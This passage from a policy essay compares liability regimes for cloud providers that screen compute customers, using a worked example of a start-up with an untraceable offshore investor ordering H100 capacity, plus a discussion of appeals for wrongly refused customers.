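Suppose two providers each wrongly refuse 1 percent of lawful customers, and their errors are independent. Of a million lawful customers, the first provider would refuse 10,000, and the second would refuse only 100 of those. If the second provider copied the first one's refusals, both would refuse all 10,000. Providers should therefore share facts that others can check, such as the number of a forged passport, rather than a list of people to refuse.

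An appeal could correct some of the remaining mistakes. A refused customer would learn which document or answer was inadequate, be able to supply a better one and have a different reviewer reconsider the decision by a fixed date. Detailed reasons could help misusers give more convincing false answers, and American banks are barred from telling a customer that they have reported a suspicion. But a provider can say "we could not confirm who owns your largest shareholder" without revealing how it learned that the first answer was false.

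Appeals cost money, and a provider that makes no profit on a small sale has little reason to handle them well. Lawmakers could impose a modest fine for ignoring an appeal. A right to damages for every wrongful refusal would go further by making the provider bear some of the customer's loss, but it would also make staff afraid to refuse anyone.

### One customer under three regimes

Suppose the two-month-old firm with no website orders a year's use of a thousand H100s for $17 million, of which $1.7 million would be the provider's profit. Its registration papers and its director's passport are genuine, but an offshore fund owns 40 percent of it. The provider asks who is behind the fund and receives a list of investors. All of them check out except one, whom nobody can trace. The provider now estimates a 1.5 percent chance that the firm is a front.

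Under strict liability capped at ten times the annual fee, a front could cost the provider $170 million. The expected liability is $2.55 million, more than the profit, so the provider refuses the customer.

Under a duty to ask with a defence for reasonable inquiry, the provider instead accepts the order. It has asked, checked and recorded the answers, and one small investor it can't trace probably doesn't give it reason to know of any misuse.

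The third regime adapts Ball's shield from developers to cloud providers. If the private body requires only registration papers and a passport, a certified provider never needs to ask about the fund. With a stricter body, the results would be closer to those under the duty to ask.

| Who the customer really is | Capped strict liability | Duty to ask, with a defence | Certification, with a shield |
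|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with one untraceable investor | Refused | Served after questions | Served without questions about the fund |
| Front that won't identify the fund's investors | Refused | Refused | Served |
| Front with a convincing false list | Refused | Served | Served |

The provider can't tell the start-up from the front with the false list, so under each regime it serves both or neither. If serving such a firm is worth a total of $5 million to everyone involved, the provider should accept a 1.5 percent risk that the firm is a front, unless a front would do more than about $333 million of damage. The duty to ask gives the better result when the damage is below that figure, and capped strict liability does when it is above.

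The cap stops working when the possible harm is far larger. If a front could do $10 billion of damage, the provider should refuse any customer with more than a one in 2,000 chance of being a front. But with a cap of $170 million, it could still profit from serving customers whose chance is as high as one in 100. For services that dangerous, a regulator would have to approve each customer in advance or set the standard of proof itself.
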